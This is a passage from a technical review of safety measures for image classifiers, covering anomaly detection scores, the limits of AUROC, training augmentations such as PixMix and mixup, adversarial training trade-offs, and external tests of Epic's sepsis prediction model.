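No score was best in every case. The energy score was barely better than confidence, and Mahalanobis distance did badly when there were many classes. Outlier exposure did best on near anomalies, but it did worse than an ordinary network on the far anomalies of ImageNet-200.

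The choice of sample outliers may explain this. For ImageNet-200, the outliers came from ImageNet's other 800 classes, so they were photographs of objects, much like the near anomalies and less like the textures among the far ones. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers and one of the two near test sets were both ImageNet photographs, though from different classes. Outlier exposure may therefore help much less with anomalies that the developer did not foresee. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on the full ImageNet, partly because sample outliers that do not overlap with the test anomalies are hard to find.

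In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to the equal probabilities because they train the network to ignore useful information, such as the fact that a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. They instead use the network's own probabilities as the target, softened by a temperature that the network learns during training. On CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC for far anomalies from 0.814 to 0.860 but did not change the 0.883 for near anomalies. For far anomalies on ImageNet-200, the AUROC was 0.892, still below the ordinary network's 0.901.

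### Looking for confidence that falls easily

An anomaly may also reveal itself by how easily its confidence falls. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the confidence of an image with the lowest confidence they can find close to it:

$$g^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k\, p_k(x+\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change of at most $\epsilon$ to each pixel. The method computes which way to move each pixel to lower the confidence, takes a few small steps and keeps the lowest confidence it finds. If a known and an unknown object both start with a confidence of 0.95, the first may fall only to 0.93 and the second to 0.70, which makes them easy to tell apart.

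Kalita and Singh found that consistency checks added little to confidence on clean images, but they applied fixed, mild changes and looked for errors on known classes. Chen and colleagues instead search for the most damaging change and try to detect inputs from unknown classes.

On CIFAR-10, the search method helped most with anomalies that resembled the training images. A detector based on plain confidence raised false alarms on 53% of the known images when set to catch 95% of the anomalies from CIFAR-100, and the search method reduced this to 38%. For handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, false alarms rose from 24% to 29%. The average false alarm rate across all six test sets fell from 37% to 31%, but the nearest-neighbor score did better, at 28%.

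The search worked much better on a network trained to withstand image corruptions, where the best version averaged 20% false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.950. Such training makes confidence steadier on known images, so a large drop is a clearer sign of an anomaly. The method helped little on ImageNet, and only with near anomalies. Chen and colleagues found that confidence in known images also falls more easily when a network has more classes.

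### What AUROC hides

AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, but the share of alarms that are real does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, and a detector flags 95% of the anomalies and 10% of the normal inputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. If half of the inputs were anomalies, about 90% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

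In general, with $\pi$ for the share of anomalies, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one input in 100 is anomalous, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be real. Even with Chen and colleagues' best result, an AUROC of 0.950, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be real.

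Raising 1,085 alarms to find 95 anomalies may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a check of a second sensor, but not if each one stops a car. If an alarm cancels the classifier's label, false alarms also discard correct labels. For example, if the classifier is right on 90% of the 990 inputs flagged by mistake, the system loses 891 correct labels.

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) counted an alarm on a familiar image as harmful if it canceled a right label and useful if it canceled a wrong one. They tested three monitors, which checked a network's inputs, internal values and outputs, on 79 datasets with novel classes, noise, severe sensor failures, distribution shift or adversarial attacks. The monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. The test predates many current detection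 scores, but few later comparisons measure how an alarm affects the whole system.

### A known object in fog

Consistency and anomaly detection can conflict. A consistent classifier should still label a car as a car in fog, where an alarm would be a nuisance, but an unknown object in clear weather should trigger an alarm. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changes of class and changes of appearance as two separate dimensions of shift. A system needs a detector for changes of class when it meets a bicycle but has no class for bicycles, and a detector for changes of appearance when it has to work at night.

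Ordinary benchmarks mix changes in class with changes in appearance. *COOkeD* (2025) points out that far anomalies differ from the training images in both, which makes them easier to detect. A detector that reacted only to image style could do well on such a test and still flag every image of a known class, such as cars, taken in fog.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a test in which a detector must accept known objects whose appearance has changed and still flag unknown classes. They also proposed a detection score that combines a measure of high-level features, which reflect both class and style, with a measure of low-level image statistics, which reflect only style, so that the style cancels out.

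In the OpenOOD version of the test, the familiar images include corrupted photographs, newly collected ones and objects in other styles. Zhang and colleagues report that every current approach performed considerably worse in this setting than in the standard one. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a newer score that did no better on the test than most comparable methods. An older method called ASH did best.

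Other researchers argue that a detector should flag some changes in appearance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that these changes range from harmless corruption to artifacts that make the task impossible, and that a system should discard its predictions when such artifacts are present. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats changes in appearance as something to detect, because they can make a network's output unreliable.

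The satellite images of Lehmann and colleagues support this objection. Under moderate cloud, the classifiers mislabeled most images, so an alarm would have been appropriate even though every class was known. Whether the classifier still works on an input is a more useful criterion than the input's class alone. Fog should raise an alarm only if the classifier can't handle it, so the right threshold depends on the classifier. The cause of the alarm matters too, because a noisy image may only need denoising, while a new kind of object may need a new class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore tries to distinguish kinds of shift instead of only reporting that one has occurred.

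### How training changes detection

The best score also depends on how the network learned its features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained in several ways. For finding errors on known classes, simple scores based on the class probabilities did best with both. For finding anomalies, the results varied:

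- With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin did best on near anomalies, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the anomalies grew less similar.
- With vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an input's features the main patterns in the training features fail to reproduce.

These differences were related to neural collapse, a tendency of long-trained networks to pack the features of each class tightly around their average and spread the averages evenly apart. Scores that measure distance to class averages or boundaries worked better in more collapsed networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite Harun and colleagues, who found that stronger collapse improved anomaly detection but made networks generalize less well to shifted inputs. The conflict between ignoring fog and noticing unknown objects may therefore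 arise partly in training, before anyone chooses a score.

Higher classifier accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the ordinary recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularization, such as mixup. No detector was best for every recipe.

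Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use measurements of collapse to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new network without needing sample anomalies. They fitted the method on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. The gap to the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller for the best score on the shortlist than for the strongest fixed choice. This comparison favors the shortlist, because a developer without sample anomalies wouldn't know which of its scores was best.

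### One score for unknown inputs, another for likely errors

A system has to reject both unknown inputs and likely errors on known ones, and one score may not serve both purposes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, assess the two tasks together. Their system accepts a label only if an anomaly score passes one threshold and a confidence score passes another. An accepted label counts as a success only if the input belongs to a known class and the label is right. The joint F1 score is

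$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right labels accepted}}{\text{all labels accepted} + \text{all inputs of known classes}}$$

Suppose a system receives 1,000 known inputs and 1,000 unknown ones. It accepts 700 of the known inputs and labels 650 of those correctly, but it also accepts 150 of the unknown ones. Its F1 score is 1,300/(850 + 1,000), or 0.70. Li and colleagues report the highest score that any pair of thresholds achieves.

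Results for CutMix, a training method that pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, show why separate tests can mislead. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, CutMix gave a ResNet-18 slightly higher accuracy and made it better at detecting handwritten digits as anomalies. But the model's confidence scores became worse at separating correct predictions from errors on the known classes. A developer who looked only at accuracy and anomaly detection would choose CutMix, but ordinary training scored better on the joint measures.

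That conclusion depends on the anomaly score. Averaged over four sets of far anomalies, ordinary training also had the higher joint F1 with the score from the example, but CutMix had the higher joint F1 with nearest neighbors, at 0.598 versus 0.583.

The next table shows how much a second score helped, measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve. Lower is better, and every accepted unknown input counts as an error. The right column uses the anomaly score that did best in each row.

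| Known classes and anomalies | Confidence alone | With a second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet, far | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

The second score helped much more with far anomalies than with near ones. Near anomalies are often more dangerous because people are also less likely to notice them. The joint F1 score improved less, by about 0.02 on the far anomalies of CIFAR-100 and by less than 0.01 in the other rows.

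Two scores can never do worse than one in this assessment, because setting one score's threshold low enough to accept every input has the same effect as not using that score. But thresholds chosen in advance may not work as well in use. Li and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies, then applied them to handwritten digits. Using both scores gave an F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.249 for the anomaly score alone and 0.244 for confidence alone. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 0.319, so using the wrong ones lowered F1 by about five times as much as adding confidence to the anomaly score raised it.

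### Using anomaly scores to adjust confidence

A system can also use an anomaly score to lower the classifier's confidence instead of rejecting the input. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* tests this on a small physical self-driving car on an indoor track. A network uses the camera image to predict the probability that the car will still be safely on the track a given number of frames later.

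1. A second network, trained on normal driving, compresses each camera image and reconstructs it. Large reconstruction errors indicate an unfamiliar image and give a score $\rho$ between 0 and 1.
2. A score $\delta$, also between 0 and 1, measures unusual steering and motion.
3. The system averages the safety prediction over nine versions of the image, eight of them slightly altered.
4. It divides the logit of this average by a temperature that rises with the two scores:

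$$T = T_0 \, e^{\,w_\rho \rho \,+\, w_\delta \delta}$$

$T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature, and held-out data determine the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$. If $T_0 = w_\rho = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, a prediction of 0.95 does not change for a familiar image but falls to 0.75 when $\rho = 1$.

The researchers fitted the weights on normal driving and artificial disturbances such as fog and image compression. They then tested the car with four real disturbances of other kinds: darkness, blur, errors in the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays.

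| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Temperature based on distance to training features | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered images | 0.162 |
| Averaging and reconstruction error | 0.116 |
| Averaging, reconstruction error and motion score | 0.116 |

Averaging accounts for much of the improvement, and reconstruction error accounts for most of the rest. Adding the motion score did not improve calibration, apparently because a car with faulty steering soon reaches places where the camera image is also unusual.

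The evidence comes from one car on one track. The ECE was 0.116 under the disturbances and 0.121 in normal driving, so the method made confidence about as reliable with the disturbances as without them, but not very reliable in either case. The method also suits this task because one of the two answers, safe or unsafe, is always right. When an object belongs to an unknown class, every available label is wrong, and a higher temperature can't correct that. With three classes, even an unlimited temperature leaves each label with a probability of 0.33, so the system still has to reject the input.

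## Training methods that affect several safety measures

Temperature scaling and anomaly scores each address one weakness of a trained network. A training method that improved all five safety measures would save developers from having to improve each one separately and risk one fix undoing another. The most promising candidates alter the training images, which most developers already do to add variety to a limited collection.

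### Four ways to alter an image

- Mixup blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another and divides the label by area. If a patch from a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat.
- AugMix applies several random series of edits to one photograph, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colors, and blends the results with the original. The label stays the same.
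- PixMix repeatedly mixes a photograph with abstract pictures or with edited copies of itself. The label again stays the same.

With $C_1, C_2, C_3$ for three series of edits, $w_1, w_2, w_3$ for random weights that sum to 1, and $m$ for a random number between 0 and 1, AugMix turns a photograph $x$ into

$$A(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, C_i(x)$$

The mixed labels used in CutMix and mixup can be wrong. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) point out in *IPMix* that a CutMix patch from a cat photograph may contain only background, although the label still includes a share for "cat." With mixup, a blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8.

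PixMix avoids this problem by using pictures that belong to none of the classes. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals, which are patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales, and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. They argue that such pictures add structure to the training images, whereas random noise adds only disorder. For each training photograph, PixMix works as follows:

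1. Start with either the photograph or an edited copy of it, with equal probability.
2. Choose a random number of mixing rounds from 0 to 4.
3. In each round, pick either a newly edited copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, and combine it with the current image by adding or multiplying pixel values with random weights.
4. Train the network on the result with the photograph's original label.

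### What PixMix improved

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with each method. The table gives all values in percent, so an AUROC of 77.7 means 0.777. The flip rate is absolute, not relative to AlexNet's as it is on ImageNet-P.

| Training | Corruption error | Flip rate | Adversarial error | RMS calibration error | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
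| Mixup | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| CutMix | 51.5 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

PixMix did best in every column. The calibration errors in the table are for corrupted images, but PixMix also halved the error on clean images, from 14.6 to 7.0. It detected anomalies nearly as well as outlier exposure (90.3), which needs a large set of sample outliers.

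The improvement against attacks was too small to matter in practice. Under attack, the ordinary network was right about 3% of the time and the PixMix network about 7%. (The paper's first table gives the ordinary network's adversarial error as 96.5 instead of 96.8, which makes the improvement slightly smaller.)

Much of the benefit came from the mixing loop rather than the fractals. Hendrycks and colleagues also ran the loop with only edited copies of the photograph and, separately, with random internet photographs in place of the abstract pictures.

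| Pictures mixed in | Corruption error | Flip rate | Adversarial error | RMS calibration error | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Edited copies only | 34.1 | 6.4 | 96.7 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| Copies and random photographs | 34.5 | 6.3 | 94.7 | 12.9 | 86.2 |
| Copies, fractals and feature visualizations | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

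Edited copies alone achieved more than 80% of the reduction in corruption error and prediction flips, and about three quarters of the gain in anomaly detection. The abstract pictures mattered most for calibration and adversarial error. Adding them roughly halved the remaining calibration error, and adversarial error hardly fell without them.

### Was PixMix the first to improve everything?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe PixMix as the first method to improve substantially on ordinary training in all five measures. But AugMix also beats ordinary training in every column of their CIFAR-100 results. Their claim that every other method made at least one measure worse refers to a table that omits AugMix.

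The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet are similar. Renditions are drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the classes. AutoAugment searches for the combination of edits that gives the highest accuracy. The mean corruption error (mCE) and mean flip rate (mFR) are relative to AlexNet.

| Training | mCE | Error on renditions | mFR | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, renditions | Anomaly AUROC |
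|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 79.7 |
| Mixup | 72.7 | 62.3 | 54.3 | 5.8 | 44.6 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 77.8 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 6.2 | 43.5 | 78.4 |
| AutoAugment | 73.8 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 84.4 |
| AugMix | 71.0 | 61.7 | 52.7 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | 65.8 | 60.1 | 51.1 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 85.7 |

AutoAugment and AugMix both beat ordinary training on every measure reported for ImageNet. The comparison leaves out adversarial attacks because accuracy under attack fell to zero with every method.

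PixMix is the only method in the main comparisons that beat ordinary training on every reported measure for all three datasets, and its gains were often much larger than those of the other methods. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, AugMix lowered the anomaly detection AUROC from 91.9 to 89.2, and AutoAugment made both prediction flips and adversarial errors more common.

The comparison also put AugMix at a disadvantage because, to save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues trained it without its consistency loss. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean flip rate of 37.6 on ImageNet for an AugMix network trained with that loss, far below the 51.1 of PixMix. A developer whose main concern is flickering labels may therefore do better with the full version of AugMix.

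### Why measures move together or apart

Corruption error and flip rate tend to rise and fall together because both are lower when a network is less sensitive to harmless changes in its input. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, the five training methods rank in the same order on both measures.

A training method can affect calibration and anomaly detection differently because calibration depends on the level of confidence, while detection depends on the difference in confidence between known and unknown inputs. Mixup seems to lower confidence on almost all inputs. On CIFAR-10, it cut the RMS calibration error from 22.7 to 12.1 on corrupted images, where the ordinary network was probably overconfident, but raised it from 6.4 to 12.5 on clean images. It also worsened anomaly detection on all three datasets.

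Mixup and CutMix may also make known and unknown inputs look more alike to a network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found that both methods compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest logits, which makes known images overlap more with unknown ones.

It is less clear why mixup more than doubled the calibration error on renditions, from 19.7 to 44.6. Huang and colleagues found a similar increase, from 19.9 to 41.7, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Mixup improved calibration on ImageNet's artificial corruptions, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

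PixMix also improves anomaly detection, which is surprising because it trains the network to assign strange-looking images to ordinary classes. Hendrycks and colleagues, who observed the improvement, note that this training might be expected to make anomalies harder to detect. The result may partly reflect the kinds of anomalies tested, since several of their test sets consist of noise or computer-generated blobs rather than photographs of unknown objects.

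### An earlier comparison

In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020), first presented at a workshop in 2019, Chun, Oh and colleagues compared many training methods that add little computation. They trained a PyramidNet on CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy, calibration, anomaly detection and resistance to attacks, corruption and partly covered images.

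Combining label smoothing, Cutout (which blanks out a square of each image) and ShakeDrop (which adds random noise inside the network) improved nearly all the safety measures that Chun and colleagues tested. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 8.0% to 1.5%, and the error rate on partly covered images fell from 72% to 26%. Only the anomaly detection error rose, from 18.1% to 18.4%. The study did not measure consistency.

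Hendrycks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that altering images improves robustness at the expense of anomaly detection. Mixup had that effect in the study, but CutMix had the opposite effect. It raised the error on corrupted images from 45.1% to 49.8% and lowered the anomaly detection error from 18.1% to 11.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that CutMix made anomaly detection worse in their own tests. The two studies used different networks and anomalies, so neither result is enough to show how CutMix affects anomaly detection in general.

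Methods that help individually can do harm when combined. In Chun and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing alone lowered ECE from 8.0% to 2.5%, but adding it to mixup raised ECE from 7.9% to 15.2%, probably because mixup had already lowered confidence enough. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and AugMix each reduced the RMS calibration error from 14.6 to between 6.3 and 10.5, but applying all three in sequence raised it to 25.6 and made the network less accurate. In contrast, adding CutMix to PixMix lowered the calibration error on corrupted images from 8.1 to 6.0 and left the other safety measures almost unchanged.

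### The costs of adversarial training

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, has the sharpest trade-offs. In Chun and colleagues' tests, it reduced the error rate under a simple attack from 84% to 52% but raised the error rate on clean images from 16% to 27%. The network also did worse on corrupted images and anomalies. Erichson and colleagues explain that adversarial training protects against changes in fine detail, whereas many common corruptions alter an image's broader features.

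Adversarial training can make predictions more consistent and confidence better calibrated, although Hendrycks and colleagues write that it improves only adversarial robustness. In their appendix, one adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 38.5 on ImageNet, compared with 58.0 for ordinary training, and a calibration error of 10.2 on renditions, compared with 19.7. Both results were also better than PixMix's. But the network misclassified 45.5% of clean images, up from 23.9% with ordinary training, so many of its consistent predictions were wrong.

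The size of the attacks used in training makes a large difference. Krumpl and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks trained on attacks of different sizes, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The AUROC is an average over 21 detectors and several kinds of anomalies.

| Attack size in training | Accuracy | ECE | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.90 | 3.50 | 88.90 |
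| 0.5 | 73.22 | 1.58 | 87.50 |
| 1 | 70.50 | 3.35 | 85.99 |
| 5 | 56.15 | 12.65 | 74.45 |

Training with small attacks improved calibration but modestly reduced accuracy, while training with large ones worsened all three measures. This is plausibly because adversarial training shrinks the margins between logits, which at first corrects overconfidence and then, as attacks get larger, makes the network underconfident.

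### Later tests and successors

Huang and colleagues repeated much of the PixMix comparison. On four convolutional networks, PixMix lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 50.0% to 30.3%. AugMix lowered it to 33.4%, closer to PixMix than in the original paper. On ImageNet, PixMix had a mean flip rate of 50.8, almost exactly the original figure.

PixMix had worse results on a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. It cut calibration error from 14.8 to 4.9 but raised the error rate on clean images from 40.1% to 48.7%. AugMix reduced calibration error to 6.4 and the clean error rate to 35.3%. PixMix's success on convolutional networks therefore may not extend to transformers, at least when the training set is small.

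Krumpl and colleagues confirm the gain in calibration on ImageNet but not the gain in anomaly detection.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.90 | 3.50 | 88.90 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 1.49 | 88.07 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 2.19 | 87.29 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 |

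Networks trained with PixMix detected anomalies slightly less well than networks trained in the ordinary way, and longer PixMix training made detection slightly worse. Hendrycks and colleagues had used a single detector, based on the largest softmax probability, and a partly different set of anomalies. Krumpl and colleagues attribute 21% of the variation in AUROC to particular pairings of network and detector, far more than to either alone. Developers should therefore choose the training method and the detector together.

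Mixup and CutMix also harmed calibration on clean images far more than in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, where calibration hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained an already trained network for another 90 epochs, which may have limited the harm.

Huang and colleagues' IPMix extends PixMix by mixing abstract pictures into small patches as well as whole images. With the same kind of wide ResNet that Hendrycks and colleagues used, it lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images to 28.6%, the flip rate to 4.3% and the calibration error on clean images to 2.8. The adversarial error was still 89.4%. Training took about 16% longer than ordinary training.

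Even within IPMix, ordinary edits such as changes in brightness helped some measures and hurt another. Removing them lowered the adversarial error to 87.8% but raised the calibration error from 2.8 to 8.6.

NoisyMix, from Erichson and colleagues, targets consistency more directly by combining mixup, random noise and AugMix's edits with a consistency loss. It reduced the mean flip rate on ImageNet to 28.5 and slightly raised accuracy. Erichson and colleagues call its predictions well calibrated, but Krumpl and colleagues measured an ECE of 12.9% on clean images, more than three times that of ordinary training.

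Researchers still disagree about whether altered images should keep their original labels. *InstructMixup* (2026) edits only part of an image and keeps its label. It reports an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, the lowest among the mixing methods it compares, and attributes this to the unchanged labels. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) instead uses an image generator to produce training images with mixed labels. Both may be right if the harm comes from labels that don't match the image rather than from mixed labels themselves.

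### Do large pretrained networks still need this?

Many developers now start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images. *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures, including accuracy, calibration and three kinds of robustness. Training on a larger labeled collection improved most measures, especially accuracy, calibration and robustness to corruption. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the size of the pretraining collection had no effect on the calibration of one convolutional network after temperature scaling.

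Pretraining on the larger collection made transformers less resistant to attacks. Hesse and colleagues also studied networks pretrained on unlabeled images. Retraining all layers of these networks on ImageNet improved most measures but not calibration, while training only the final layer improved calibration but worsened most other measures.

The study did not test whether PixMix or a similar method would improve these networks further, and it did not measure flips or anomaly detection. Further improvement may be possible, since Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary edits still noticeably changed the features of six widely used image encoders. But a large collection of training images already contains much of the variety that altered images provide, so the benefit may be smaller than on CIFAR-100. To find out, a developer would have to retrain the same pretrained network with and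 without the method.

### What a combined score can hide

Hesse and colleagues propose a single score, QUBA, for ranking classifiers across all nine of their measures, with weights that users can change. They left out anomaly detection because the result depends on the detector, so a classifier with a high QUBA score may still be poor at recognizing unknown objects.

An average can also hide a failure on one of the measures it includes. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, mixup changed the five measures as follows. The error for anomaly detection is 100 minus AUROC.

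| Measure | Ordinary | Mixup | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption error | 50.0 | 48.0 | 4% |
| Flip rate | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11% |
| Adversarial error | 96.8 | 97.4 | −1% |
| RMS calibration error | 31.2 | 13.0 | 58% |
| Anomaly detection error | 22.3 | 28.3 | −27% |
| Average | | | 9% |

Mixup improves this average by 9%, but the large gain in calibration hides a loss in anomaly detection. That loss would make the classifier worse for a car that has to notice unknown objects.

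A training method's effects can also vary within one measure. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognize kinds of places and tested them on seven sets of anomalies. PixMix raised the average AUROC from 64.2 to 87.6, but three of the sets were noise or blobs, which the network trained with PixMix detected perfectly. On the other four sets, the average rose only from 71.9 to 78.4, and on photographs of unfamiliar places AUROC rose from 61.5 to 62.3. The adversarially trained network with a mean flip rate of 38.5 had a lower flip rate than the ordinary network under most perturbations, but a higher one under changes in brightness (80 versus 62).

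Dividing by accuracy can also give a less accurate network a higher robustness score. Hesse and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. A network that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and one that falls from 50% to 40% scores 0.80, although the first is more accurate on both kinds of images.

Even if the weights in a combined score are changed, a large gain on one measure can still make up for a loss on another. It is safer to set a minimum for each measure that matters in the intended use, reject any network that misses one, and use the combined score only to choose among the rest. For the car, the minimum for anomaly detection should come from tests on photographs of unfamiliar objects, not from an average that includes noise.

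## Testing and monitoring in medicine and content moderation

A classifier that does well in its developer's tests can do much worse in use. Outside evaluators have found this with a model that warns hospitals of sepsis and with filters that screen chatbot prompts and responses. The measures used for image classifiers also apply to both.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as a regression model with fixed coefficients, so every hospital got the same formula.

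In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The researchers also found that the model was poorly calibrated. The table shows the results when a score of 6 or higher triggered an alert.

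| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 5% of those without one. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it flagged, so it could have helped in only 183 cases.

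Part of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version in which AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model averaged 0.65 in Northwell Health's review of Epic's prediction tools.

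### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it on local data. For each system, they found the score cutoff that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

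| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients reaching that score who got sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores at that level followed by sepsis during the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

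Wong and colleagues put their calibration plots in a supplement and say little about them, but the last row of the table allows a rough check. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects risk, so a doctor might read 37 as a 37% chance of sepsis. At Emory, sepsis followed only 14% of scores of 37 or more, when it should have followed at least 37% if that reading were right. The scores were too high as percentages at all four sites, despite the local training.

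The measured alert burden also depends on what the evaluator counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical patient in Michigan had 93 of them. A patient-level test counts a case as detected if any score crosses the threshold before the onset of sepsis, but staff have to deal with each alert separately. When alerts are counted individually, a hospital would handle 21 to 35 for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate.

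The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the threshold of 14 caught only about 42% of the total.

### Why calibration needs a test at each site and for each group

Hospitals differ in how common sepsis is, and this alone can ruin calibration, as it did for the two clinics earlier. If a model calibrated in Oregon moved to MetroHealth and only the sepsis rate differed, the correction for label shift would lower a predicted probability of 30% to 11%. The AUROC would not change, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would miss the problem. Real hospitals also differ in their tests, treatments and record keeping, which no such formula corrects. Similarly, rankings from ImageNet did not hold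 for the medical images discussed earlier.

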